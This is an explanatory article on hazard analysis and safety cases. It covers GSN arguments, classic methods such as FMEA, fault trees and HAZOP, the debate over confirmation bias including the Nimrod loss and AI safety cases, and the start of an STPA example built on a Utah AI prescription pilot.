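# Hazard Analysis and Safety Cases for AI Systems

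## What are a safety case and a hazard analysis, and how are they connected?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. A hazard analysis is a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power, rail, aviation and defence have used both for decades, and AI developers have begun to adopt them. A company that wants to release a powerful model has to convince someone, at least its own board, that the release is safe enough. A safety case sets out the reasons in a form that other people can check.

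Usually, a hazard analysis produces a list of hazards and the safety case's argument then addresses each one, so any hazard missing from the list will also be missing from the argument.

### The safety case

Safety engineers still use the definition in Kelly's (2003) *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*: a safety case should present "a clear, comprehensive and defensible argument" that a system is "acceptably safe" in a given context. Kelly uses "acceptably" because absolute safety is impossible, so the case has to show that the remaining risk is tolerable by some agreed standard. Context matters just as much, since almost anything, including Kelly's example of a house brick, is dangerous in the wrong hands or the wrong place. The "system" can be a network of pipes, a piece of software or a set of operating procedures. "Assurance case" is the general term, which also covers arguments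 about other properties, such as security.

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as that a control system can tolerate the failure of any single component. Evidence is material that directly supports a claim, such as test results, analyses, inspection reports and service records. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an argument as a connected series of claims intended to establish an overall claim.

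Many real safety cases have strong evidence but weak arguments. Kelly, who had reviewed a number of them, often found hundreds of pages of analysis with little explanation of how it related to the safety objectives. He points out that a company can have a document called "the Safety Case" without having an actual safety case.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces safety cases to three British disasters: the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant in 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. At Flixborough, several tonnes of cyclohexane escaped after a badly executed modification to the plant, and 28 people died. Barrell (1992), then head of offshore safety at the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, wrote that Flixborough had profoundly influenced the country's approach to major hazards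 on land. After Lord Cullen's public inquiry into Piper Alpha, the government made safety cases a formal requirement for the offshore industry.

Before safety case regimes, a regulator wrote detailed codes and an operator claimed safety by following them. Kelly notes that standards existed and that the people behind Piper Alpha were not wholly ignorant of safety, but they had failed to demonstrate that they had thought about it systematically. Under a safety case regime, the operator has to make that demonstration and the regulator examines it. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, reviewed the practice in six British industries and recall Cullen's view that a safety case should first assure the operators themselves that they have been thorough, and only then the regulator.

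### Losses, hazards and the hazard log

A loss is an outcome that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) counts death, injury, pollution, a failed mission and a leak of sensitive information as losses. A hazard is a state of the system that, together with worst-case conditions around it, leads to a loss.

The two definitions separate what engineers can control from what they can't. The designers of a nuclear power plant can control the release of radioactive material, but they can't control the wind or how close the nearest city is, which partly determine whether a release kills anyone. So the release is the hazard, and the deaths are the loss. A hazard is also different from its causes. "Brake failure" is a cause, and Leveson and Thomas warn that people who list causes as hazards tend to overlook other, less obvious causes of the same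 dangerous state. A risky condition is also not a hazard if the system has to be in it to do its job. An aircraft in flight could crash, but flying is its purpose, so the hazard is a condition such as flying too close to another aircraft.

Engineers maintain a hazard log, which records the hazards they have identified and what they have done about each. The safety case normally summarises the log and refers to it.

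### Three older ways of searching

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works forward from cause to effect. The analyst takes one component, lists the ways it can fail and works out what each failure would do to the whole system. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) gives the question behind all such methods as "What happens if--?" Its example is a pair of amplifiers in parallel, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. In 90% of failures the amplifier goes open-circuit, which does no harm while the other one works. In 5% it shorts, and a short in either amplifier makes the whole system fail. The analyst knows too little about the remaining 5% and cautiously treats them as equally serious. Each amplifier therefore has two serious kinds of failure, each with a probability of 5 in 100,000, which gives a total of 2 in 10,000 for the pair. Counting every amplifier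 failure as a system failure would have given a figure ten times higher.

Fault tree analysis (FTA) works backward from an unwanted event, such as the failure of a main engine. The analyst asks what could have caused the event, then what could have caused those causes, and joins the causes with AND and OR. For example, if a system fails when part A fails and either B or C fails too, the smallest combinations of failures that bring it down are A with B, and A with C. If a combination has only one member, that failure alone can bring down the system. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, stress that a fault tree covers only part of what could go wrong: one unwanted event, which somebody has to think of beforehand, and those faults that the analyst judges realistic.

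A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) identifies ways a design could deviate from what was intended, then examines the causes and consequences of each deviation. A team goes through the design part by part and asks how each property of the part could depart from the designer's intention. The study leader prompts the team with a fixed set of guide words. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standard *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) gives seven basic ones: no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse and other than. It adds four for timing and sequence (early, late, before, after). For example, applying "more" to the flow of insulin from a pump gives the team a deviation to discuss. The team then looks for possible causes of the extra flow and its consequences for the patient. According to the standard, the value of the study depends on how accurately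 the drawings and documents represent the design.

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a newer method that looks for unsafe commands and missing feedback as well as for broken parts.

Nobody using the older methods can be sure of having found every hazard. Vesely and colleagues wrote in their handbook that, for most systems, forward methods cannot identify all possible hazards, and that time, money and staff limit how many are found. This matters a great deal when someone bases a safety argument on the results.

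### Reading an argument in words

Safety engineers usually set out their arguments as diagrams, in one of two notations. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a rectangle holds a claim, called a goal. A parallelogram holds a strategy, the reasoning that connects a claim to the smaller claims beneath it. A circle, called a solution, refers to a piece of evidence. Other shapes hold the context in which a claim applies and the assumptions behind it. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE) represents much the same information with the three elements in its name. Both kinds of diagram can be read from the top down as an argument in which smaller claims support the main claim and evidence supports the smaller claims.

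Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) only makes an argument clearer. The Safety-Critical Systems Club cautions that writing an argument in GSN doesn't establish that it is true.

Hawkins illustrates the construction with a pump that delivers controlled doses of insulin. In words, the start of the argument goes like this:

- **Top claim:** the infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use.
- **Context:** the design document defines the pump, and the user's guide defines routine use. "Adequately safe" means that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable.
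- **Strategy:** take each credible hazard in the hazard log in turn.
- **Supporting claims:** one for each of the three hazards in the log, which are blood sugar below the safe minimum, blood sugar above the safe maximum, and infection from using the pump.

Under each supporting claim the developer adds smaller claims until evidence can support them directly. (A strict reader of Leveson and Thomas might object that infection is closer to a loss than to a hazard. The IEC standard defines a hazard more loosely, as a source of potential harm, and working logs often mix the two.)

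Hazard analysis supplies the list of hazards that the strategy covers, and it can also supply evidence at the bottom of the argument. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's example of a solution is a fault tree for one hazard. A mistake in that evidence weakens one branch of the argument, but a mistake in the list is a different kind of problem.

### What happens when a hazard is missing

If we delete infection from the log, the strategy is still to "take each credible hazard in the hazard log in turn", but the log has only two entries and the argument only two branches. Each branch may end in excellent evidence, and the top claim stays the same. A reviewer who checks the argument against the log will find that they match, even though the pump can still infect people.

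If a developer records infection in the hazard log but never addresses it, the gap is visible because the safety case diagram contains a claim with nothing underneath. GSN marks such a claim as undeveloped with a small hollow diamond, but has no symbol for a claim that nobody thought to write.

Hawkins's example has such a gap. Earlier experience with infusion pumps had shown that some patients are allergic to the materials, but the original log of three hazards did not include this. The three-branch argument still looked complete. Hawkins adds the hazard to the log and a fourth branch to the argument. Rereading the three branches would not have revealed the missing hazard, which was known from pumps already in use.

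One way to partly address the general problem is to state in the argument that the list of hazards is complete. The GSN standard gives a sample assumption that does this: "All credible hazards have been identified". Sujan and colleagues likewise say a safety case should demonstrate, among other things, that all risks have been identified. Stating the assumption is better than hiding it because a reviewer can then challenge it, but GSN defines an assumption as a statement the author leaves without support. Hawkins goes further and asks for evidence of whether the search for hazards was rigorous, whether qualified people carried it out, who reviewed it, and how users will report new hazards once the pump is in service. This evidence is useful but indirect, because a careful search by qualified people can still miss a hazard.

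A missing hazard can also distort the risk estimate. Vesely and colleagues imagine an analysis that covers only events with a probability of about 1 in 1,000 or more and leaves out rarer ones, at about 1 in 10,000. The engineers then add a backup, which lowers the probability of the events they studied to 1 in a million. The omitted events still have a probability of 1 in 10,000, so the analysis makes the system look a hundred times safer than it is. Making the studied events even less likely would widen the difference.

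### Two orders of work

Whether a hazard list has gaps depends partly on how hard people looked for hazards, which depends on what they were trying to do. Someone who wants to finish a safety case has a reason to decide that three hazards are enough. Critics of safety cases, especially the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, argue that the format encourages confirmation bias, the tendency to seek, notice and credit evidence for what one already believes or is trying to show.

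A team can search for hazards first, change the design to deal with them, and then use its findings and changes to argue that the system is safe. Or it can first claim that the system is safe and then gather support for the claim, often when the design is already largely settled. Leveson (2026) argues in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* for starting the hazard search at the beginning of development, while design changes are still cheap.

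You can't necessarily tell from the finished diagram which way a team worked, because every such diagram puts the claim at the top. The standard method for drawing one, which Kelly devised and Hawkins builds on, starts with writing down the top claim. Hawkins insists that this doesn't assume the claim is true, and that the developer is setting out to assess whether it holds, but a developer who had already decided that it holds would write the same thing.

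## Do safety cases drift toward confirming that a system is safe?

Nancy Leveson thinks safety cases drift toward confirming that a system is safe because of how people treat evidence once they have a conclusion to defend. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she criticises safety cases only in the narrow sense of an argument for why a system is safe. Some replies to her defend a whole programme of risk management that ends in an argument, so the two sides are sometimes discussing different things.

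### Leveson's argument

Leveson, in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, a set of lecture slides, makes the argument in a few lines. Expanded a little, it goes like this:

1. A developer who writes a safety case sets out to show that the system is safe.
2. There is always some way to argue this, whether or not it is true, and always some evidence to cite.
3. People notice and interpret evidence in ways that fit the goal they have set themselves, so evidence of danger gets less attention.
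4. The finished argument is therefore a poor guide to whether the system is safe, and regulators should not certify a system on the strength of it.

Leveson also complains that safety work often starts too late and focuses on complying with rules instead of building safety into the system. Anyone who finds a serious hazard that late has to ask colleagues to undo finished work.

A lot depends on step 2. Almost any system that reaches certification has passed hundreds of tests, so its developer will always have something to cite. But the conclusion requires that the developer can always make the argument convincing, which doesn't follow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one system in ten is unsafe, and that developers produce a convincing safety case for 95% of safe systems and 90% of unsafe ones. A regulator who reads a convincing case should then lower the probability that the system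 is unsafe only from 10% to about 9.5%. If developers could produce a convincing case for only 30% of unsafe systems, the probability would fall to about 3.4%. Leveson in effect believes that real safety cases are close to the first situation, while most of her critics believe that good practice can bring about the second.

As a remedy, she proposes reversing the task, so that certification becomes an attempt to show that the system is unsafe. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021) quotes this proposal with some sympathy. The group belongs to the Safety-Critical Systems Club and maintains the GSN standard, so it is not hostile to safety cases, yet it concedes that the charge of bias "may very well be justified". It observes that an assurance case rarely contains an argument against its own main claim, but also warns that a team told to look only for danger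 might become biased in the other direction.

### Psychology, incentives and timing

Leveson conflates several causes that would need different remedies. In the earlier insulin pump example, two patients in a trial might develop a rash where the pump touches their skin.

One engineer is sure the pump is safe, so they blame the rash on hot weather and don't investigate further. This engineer is honest but shows confirmation bias. A second engineer correctly suspects that the plastic is causing the rash, but leaves the rash out of the safety case because a delay would lose the company a contract. The problem here is the incentive. A third engineer takes the rash seriously but only hears about it after production has started. Because switching to a different plastic would take a year, this engineer settles for a warning in the user's guide.

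All three engineers might produce a safety case with no claim about allergic reactions. Asking a different question might help the first engineer, but it would not help the second, who already knows the answer and needs a reviewer with the power to refuse approval. The third needed someone to look for hazards sooner.

The working group lists several psychological tendencies besides confirmation bias in the usual sense. People scrutinise unwelcome evidence harshly but readily accept welcome evidence, which the group calls disconfirmation bias. They misread data because they expect a certain result. Someone who has spent years on a safety case may also dismiss new evidence against it, such as a rising number of failures in service. This tendency gets worse the later the evidence arrives, so timing and psychology can reinforce each other.

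The working group also blames official definitions. Britain's Military Aviation Authority defines a safety case as a case "that an air system is safe", so a document that doesn't show safety looks like a failure. The working group considers that a mistake, because people learn something important when a well-made case can't support its top claim. It prefers the Office for Nuclear Regulation's definition, under which the operator describes the hazards, the possible faults and the measures against them.

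### A dispute about the name

In February 2014 the argument reached a mailing list for safety engineers. Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld who had taught logic for decades, thought that people were misusing the term "confirmation bias". *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (Ladkin, 2014) describes it as believing something, acting as if it were true, experiencing the world as if it were true, and believing it more for that reason alone. If engineers act on a safety case and the world keeps behaving as the case predicted, they have the safe system they wanted.

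Ladkin did recognise a different fault. A reader who faces hundreds of pages and can't follow half the mathematics may accept the conclusion because so many honest people have worked so hard on it. He thought this bias was "worthy of a name" of its own.

Leveson (2014) replied in the same thread that psychologists don't define confirmation bias this way, and that Ladkin found the phenomenon limited because he had defined it narrowly. She is right about the usage, and the difference matters for hazard analysis. Ladkin's definition requires someone to act on a belief and see what happens. Under the usual definition, the bias can also affect what an engineer looks for during the analysis, before anyone uses the system.

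The next day Ladkin made a better objection. Assessors in civil aviation, which some people don't count as a safety case industry, read much the same documents as assessors who apply IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems. Some companies present the same case for the same equipment to both. Whatever bias affects one group should therefore affect the other. Ladkin had worked closely with six to twelve professional assessors of critical systems and saw no difference in how they worked.

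These are one man's impressions of colleagues who read safety cases, while Leveson worries mainly about the people who write them. But the logic is sound, because even solid proof that safety case writers are biased would not count against safety cases unless people who use another method are less biased.

Ladkin did see pressure from regulation. IEC 61508 lets a developer reuse old software as "proven in use" if there is adequate documentation, but most people don't know what "adequate" means, so assessors come under pressure to accept too little. Ladkin expected incentives and vague rules to cause this problem with or without a safety case.

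### The loss of Nimrod XV230

Critics of safety cases nearly always cite the loss of Nimrod XV230, an RAF reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006 it caught fire over Helmand in Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto an exposed pipe at about 400 degrees, in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

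Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry, reviewed its findings in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. He says that the aircraft's original manufacturers took four years to write the safety case and charged several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, took part, and few people there knew the safety case existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation, when 40% of the risks were still open or not properly mitigated, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The safety case did not address the lack of fire suppression in a compartment where fuel and very hot pipes were close together.

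The fatal risk was therefore one of those the safety case had left unresolved. Unresolved risks should be easy for reviewers to spot because they are listed in the document, but the reviewers accepted this one with two-fifths of its risks unresolved. Reading the results of the manufacturers' hazard search would have helped, and a more imaginative search might have helped too.

Nobody can use Nimrod to say how much confirmation bias, or any other single cause, contributed to the safety case's faults, because several causes were present at once. Haddon-Cave lists a dozen faults of military safety cases in general, and they have very different causes. He calls such cases "self-fulfilling prophesies", because their writers argue that an aircraft is safe when they should be asking how hazards might make it unsafe. This is close to Leveson's step 3. But he also says that the cases tend to give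 the answer the customer or designer wants, and that consultants pad them to justify their invoices, which are both problems of incentives. The manufacturers had also built the Nimrods in the 1960s, so the safety case came roughly four decades after the design. Haddon-Cave describes safety cases for old aircraft as archaeology, in which people dig up design documents and ignore decades of wear. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had also stopped alarming anyone well before the safety case.

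In her slides, Leveson goes further than Haddon-Cave, writing that the investigation placed "primary responsibility" for the accident on the use of safety cases. She uses a milder phrase, "a major contributor", in MIT's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*. Haddon-Cave names seven factors, beginning with poor design and modifications in the 1960s and including budget cuts and a heavier flying schedule. The safety case is the sixth. He describes it as the best chance to catch the fault, but people missed that chance and, worse, took reassurance from the paperwork.

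He still considered safety cases "invaluable" when properly used. He recommended that the Ministry of Defence keep them, write them in-house with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, make them much shorter, and rename them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) report in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the ministry reviewed risk cases and rejected them. On notation he was closer to Leveson. He warned that people who use GSN or CAE can assume that the platform is safe and then look for support, without ever properly analysing the risk.

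Similar faults to Nimrod's had already been reported in the rail industry. Haddon-Cave points out that Lord Cullen, in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, heard that rail companies wrote safety cases mainly to satisfy the regulations, and that auditors followed paper trails without checking what happened in practice. But inquiries like these examine safety cases only after people have died, when everyone knows which hazard mattered and, as the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group remarks, weaknesses are often easy to spot. Safety cases for systems that haven't had accidents don't get public inquiries, so we can't tell from inquiries how common the faults are.

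### Can a regulator correct the bias?

Peter Wilkinson regulated North Sea oil and gas for ten years after Piper Alpha and later helped design Australia's offshore safety regulator. In *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, his review of Leveson's 2011 paper of the same title, he agrees that her points about confirmation bias are important. He says they are why Britain and Australia put so much weight on a regulator who challenges each case rigorously, and he complains that Leveson hardly discusses the regulator.

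In the invented example above, a good regulator would bring the 90% down to 30%. That seems plausible, and it addresses incentives as well as psychology, since the regulator gains nothing from the sale of the pump. But it requires well-paid and capable staff, and Wilkinson thinks American regulators have had fewer of them. It also requires reviewers who look beyond the document, since a regulator who only checks the argument against the document's own hazard list will never find the missing allergy.

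Wilkinson's sharpest criticism is of Leveson's claim that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson replies that she gives no source and that the published North Sea figures don't support the claim. The comparison would be weak even with a source, because offshore drilling was already dangerous before it had safety cases and adopted them for that reason.

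However, the figures don't show that safety cases work either. The series Wilkinson cites begins in the late 1990s, several years after the offshore regime started, so it can't be used to compare safety before and after. He acknowledges that major accidents are too rare to provide much data, that many other things affect them, and that figures for ordinary workplace injuries don't track the risk of a catastrophe.

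Wilkinson's one piece of positive evidence is a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra Group, which found "good support" for the view that Britain's safety case regulations had improved the identification and control of hazards. The assessment was the first time some organisations had thought about their operations in such a structured way. Opinions on whether the regulations improved safety culture were mixed but generally positive, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. Leveson knew of the study, and Wilkinson is disappointed that she didn't quote more of it.

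If Vectra is right, having to write a safety case made people look harder for hazards, the opposite of what Leveson would predict. But Vectra reviewed perceived benefits, and nobody counted the hazards that companies found with and without the regulations. The comparison was also with companies that had never examined their operations systematically, and Vectra attributed the improvement largely to the need for systematic review. Leveson could accept all of this and still say that the benefit came from the hazard analysis and that the safety argument built on it added nothing.

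### The objection to safety cases for AI

Wilkinson's remedy assumes a regulator who can refuse permission. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considered in 2025 what happens when the developer would probably go ahead regardless. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, he argues that writing a safety case would have "bad epistemic effects on researchers", because it puts them in the mindset of arguing that a model is safe. Leveson makes the same psychological point. Greenblatt adds that an AI company very likely wouldn't stop because it lacked a good safety case, and that there would be pressure to make the company look as good as possible. He expects that employees would become less likely to look for evidence of risk.

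Greenblatt would rather see companies publish risk reports. These would collect the strongest evidence for and against serious risk, including incidents, broken commitments, interviews with staff and dangers that nobody knows enough to rule out. They wouldn't have to reach a verdict. Outsiders without a financial stake would review them and comment publicly. Greenblatt accepts that a company could pressure the writers of a risk report too, and claims only that the explicit task would point them in a better direction.

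He also raises a good objection to his own proposal: developers should bear the burden of proof. Evidence about powerful AI will be thin, and companies can hide bad news or avoid looking for it. Without safety cases, a company might be allowed to continue because there is no compelling evidence of danger, even though it can't show that its system is safe.

Greenblatt agrees about the burden of proof but doubts that it will work, because he expects companies to write bad safety cases and doesn't expect the public to take strong action on learning that a safety case was poor. He still wants developers to say when they can no longer argue convincingly for a high degree of safety, and perhaps to include a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise. In a January 2025 essay, *AI companies are unlikely to make high assurance safety cases*, he gave companies less than a 20% chance of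 producing safety cases that justify high confidence if they build AI that outperforms top human experts within four years. He also thought that no company was likely to hold back on its own because it lacked such a safety case.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the safety engineering tradition at York, answer that Greenblatt is describing safety cases done incorrectly. Like Haddon-Cave, they use the term "paper safety" for a case that merely rubber-stamps a decision. Done properly, they say, a safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development, which is much of what Greenblatt wants. They partly agree with him, since they think current AI safety cases, which mostly argue at the point of release, could also become paper safety. They slightly overstate his view when they say he thinks safety cases are not useful tools. He would let companies write them as long as they weren't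 the main focus.

Their reply is reasonable on psychology, since a team that has recorded risks since before training began will have plenty of unfavorable evidence to consider when it writes the argument. The reply is less convincing on incentives. Greenblatt is largely predicting that companies will do the job badly, and describing how to do it well doesn't show that the prediction is wrong.

The defence that the failures weren't proper safety cases has a further problem. Wilkinson argues similarly when he calls Nimrod a "seriously flawed safety case model". He may be right, but if people identify flawed cases by the accidents that follow, proper safety cases will have a spotless record whatever their merits. The defence works only if somebody can tell a good case from a bad one before an accident.

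### Attempts to measure it

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for flaws in safety cases without waiting for an accident. They found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose three that non-specialists could follow. One covered a proposal to let aircraft over Europe fly closer together vertically, another covered managing European airspace as a unit, and the third covered a store for radioactive waste in Swiss clay. Two of the researchers read each case separately, marked reasoning they thought was faulty, and then agreed on a combined list.

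| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Separate fallacies after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced vertical separation | 15 | 18 | 29 |
| Swiss waste store | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole European airspace | 10 | 8 | 14 |

The most common fault in the vertical separation case was evidence that was irrelevant to the claim it was meant to support. For instance, the case gave four statements to support its claim that the design of the flight crew training was valid, but three of them were only assertions that parts of the training had been specified. In the whole-airspace case, the argument covered each region separately and omitted what happens when a controller hands an aircraft over to the next region.

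The two reviewers found 45 fallacies in total, only eight of which they both spotted. Part of the disagreement was only a difference in recording, because one reviewer stopped marking a recurring fault and the other marked it every time. Even so, the two trained readers often noticed different problems, which should worry anyone who relies on review as the remedy. The waste store's safety case had almost no fallacies, however, so a safety case need not be full of bad reasoning.

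Greenwell and colleagues examined three published safety cases and show that such documents can contain a lot of poor reasoning. They did not set out to show that the writers were biased, and their findings don't establish it. Everything in a safety case supports the claim that the system is safe, so any mistake in the argument will tend to favour that claim, whether the writer was biased or just careless. "Ignoring available counter-evidence" would be stronger evidence of bias. The team later included it in a classification of 33 fallacies, but their counts for the three cases don't list it separately. The sample is also very small, two of the three cases were preliminary, and nobody examined other kinds of certification document in the same way.

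Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, tested whether the notation people use to write a safety argument affects its structure. Structure doesn't show whether an argument is biased, since two people could arrange the same claims differently and both be right, or use the same layout and both ignore the same warning. To measure bias, an experimenter would need to record the available evidence against safety and count how much of it each group left out or explained away.

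*Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) later cited the experiment as "some evidence" that GSN leads to confirmation bias. A difference in structure wouldn't be even that unless something else linked the structure to missed evidence. The 2015 paper's abstract goes much further, stating that researchers have shown an untainted safety case to be extremely difficult or even impossible to produce. Neither the fallacy survey nor interviews with practitioners support a claim that strong.

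Hobbs's later paper describes the experience of his own employer, the software company BlackBerry QNX. The company had written safety cases for its operating system in six years from 2010 to 2016, and each had satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 case, it had its engineers ask how each claim and piece of evidence might be wrong. This is one of several remedies that people have tried within the safety case. The engineers found more than twenty problems that the earlier work had missed. For example, programmers were supposed to publish the results of an automatic code check with every change. They said yes when asked whether they followed this rule, but when asked whether they could think of any occasion when they hadn't, some of them admitted that they didn't always publish new results when they revised and resubmitted their code. This had bothered them for some time, but it had never seemed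 serious enough to report.

This is about as close as anyone has come to observing the effect, and professional auditors missed problems that came to light when the question was worded differently. But it is one company's account, with no comparison group. After six rounds of the old approach, any new one might have found some of the same problems. Hobbs notes that ordinary audits could have found the examples he gives.

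For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues invited 45 people and interviewed the nine who agreed, who worked on cars, railways, medical devices and aircraft. Some of them thought it dangerous that manufacturers, who write their own justifications, might overlook or omit something. The researchers interpreted this as confirmation bias "and/or conflicts of interest", without separating the psychological explanation from the commercial one. In a follow-up survey, the participants rated this problem sixth of seven, although they considered all seven at least moderately important. They rated the difficulty of navigating a very large safety case first. Three of the nine said that writing a safety case made developers think more rigorously about safety. One analyst described writing down an assumption and only then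 asking whether there was any evidence for it.

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people from their own professional networks. The interviewees' most common ways of checking a case were having colleagues review it, recording reasons why a claim might be wrong, and comparing it with checklists. Diemert and colleagues state as background that assurance cases are vulnerable to confirmation bias and that this has contributed to severe accidents, but they didn't test either claim. Much of the literature likewise treats the bias as something earlier authors have established.

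In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins review the whole body of research candidly. All three work at York, where much of the theory of safety cases began, so they have good reason to defend the method, yet they accept that the risk of confirmation bias is a credible criticism. They reject the idea that developers only ever write safety cases at the end. That is fair to York's own teaching, since researchers there have long said that the case should grow with the design, but practice can differ. Hawkins says elsewhere that people who treat the safety case as paperwork are likely to write it after the fact and be subject to confirmation bias.

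Habli and colleagues say there is only weak evidence that safety cases do any good. The main study they found relied on published literature and practitioners' self-reports, and they describe the success stories from large projects as "little more than detailed anecdotes". They add that the evidence for most other safety activities is also weak. Like Ladkin, they want a comparison, and they sketch one for aircraft software. Some developers would write a structured safety case, others would keep a detailed hazard log, and others would produce the usual certification summary. Researchers would ask how well each group understood how software could contribute to hazards, then follow the systems for five years and count the safety incidents caused by software. But Habli and colleagues doubt that a company would pay to do the same work several times, and think close observation of real projects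 is more practical.

Even their study would not separate the effect of bias from the effects of incentives or timing. Safety cases have failed badly, and the Nimrod safety case left the fatal risk open while people took it as reassurance. Nobody has measured how often writing a safety case leads developers to overlook or play down evidence of danger, or whether it does so more often than other methods. The 90% and 30% in the example near the start are invented, and no real figures exist to replace them.

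## How does STPA identify hazards?

Leveson wants engineers to look for hazards before anyone argues that a system is safe, and STPA is her method for finding them. The analyst lists the commands that people and machines give one another, then works out when each would be dangerous.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, most likely because its software switched off the descent engines too early. Leveson and Thomas explain how this could happen without any part failing. Sensors in the lander's legs were supposed to detect touchdown so that the software could cut the engines immediately, but they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this, but nobody had written it into the software requirements. The programmers had also decided to start the software early, to spread out the processor's work, so it was already running when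 the legs unfolded. It registered a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the ground, a command that would have been correct after touchdown.

Missing feedback can also cause problems. Pilots at the University of Graz kept breaking the rudder pedals in a flight simulator, although the same pedals didn't break in the real aircraft. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly when it brakes to a stop, but the simulator didn't reproduce the dip, so the pilots pressed the brakes harder and longer than they needed to. The best fix was to change the simulator's software, because stronger pedals would not have removed the cause.

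Someone using FMEA would study the sensor, the software and the engine separately and ask how each could fail. Leveson and Thomas object that this works only if the parts behave the same way alone as they do together and don't affect each other through feedback. These assumptions hold when you find an object's weight by weighing its pieces, but they often don't hold for safety.

The claim that the older methods can't identify such causes is too strong. A fault tree analyst could start from "engines shut down early" and, with enough imagination, arrive at the false signals. A HAZOP team has "early" among its guide words. But an analyst who looks for faults has little reason to question software that meets its requirements.

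STPA treats safety as a control problem. A controller gives commands to a process, receives feedback about it, and must keep it within safe limits, as air traffic controllers do when they keep aircraft apart. Leveson and Thomas use "control" broadly enough to include company procedures, regulation and the courts.

### An example: acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026 Utah approved Nolla Health's AI to write first-time acne prescriptions (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The patient answers health questions and scans their face from five angles. The software scores the acne, picks a treatment and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. It can choose from eight creams and gels (HealthDay, 2026, *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State*). The pilot is for adults with mild to moderate acne, and reasons for excluding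 a patient include pregnancy and a weakened immune system (Cybernews, *AI acne prescriptions in Utah start under review*).

Physicians check less as the pilot goes on. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the three stages:

- **First 100 patients:** two physicians independently approve each prescription before it reaches the patient.
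- **Up to 500 patients:** the AI issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
- **After that:** a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation to a physician.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives a different timetable, with daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. HealthDay's report matches the company's timetable, so the example uses the company's.

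To move to the next stage, the company needs the state's written approval, at least 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, and no serious adverse events. The law firm Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) adds that the AI must not have missed any "hard stops", cases where it should have sent an unsuitable patient straight to a physician.

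The analysis below is an illustration made for this text, and the faults it describes are invented. It isn't a published analysis or a finding about Nolla's product.

### Step 1: losses, hazards and constraints

The people with a stake in the system first decide which losses they want to prevent. For the acne pilot, they might choose three:

- **L-1:** the treatment injures a patient or an unborn child.
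- **L-2:** a patient's health gets worse because they don't get the care they need.
- **L-3:** an outsider obtains a patient's photographs or health data.

Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to write down any loss they decide to leave out. This example leaves out L-3 to stay short, but a real analysis should keep it.

The analyst then lists the hazards and puts the losses that each could cause in brackets:

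- **H-1:** a patient has a medicine from the pilot that is harmful for them to use [L-1].
- **H-2:** a patient in the pilot goes without treatment or a referral that they need [L-2].

Neither hazard mentions the AI or the camera, because faults in those would be causes of hazards. Leveson and Thomas also warn against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard. "The patient receives an unsafe prescription", for example, doesn't specify what to prevent. They recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards, partly because omissions are easier to see in a short list.

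Turning each hazard around gives a safety constraint, a condition that the system has to meet:

- **SC-1:** no patient may have a medicine from the pilot that is harmful for them to use [H-1].
- **SC-2:** every patient in the pilot must get the treatment or referral they need [H-2].

A constraint can also cover what to do when prevention fails:

- **SC-3:** if a patient does have a harmful medicine, someone must find out and get them to stop using it [H-1].

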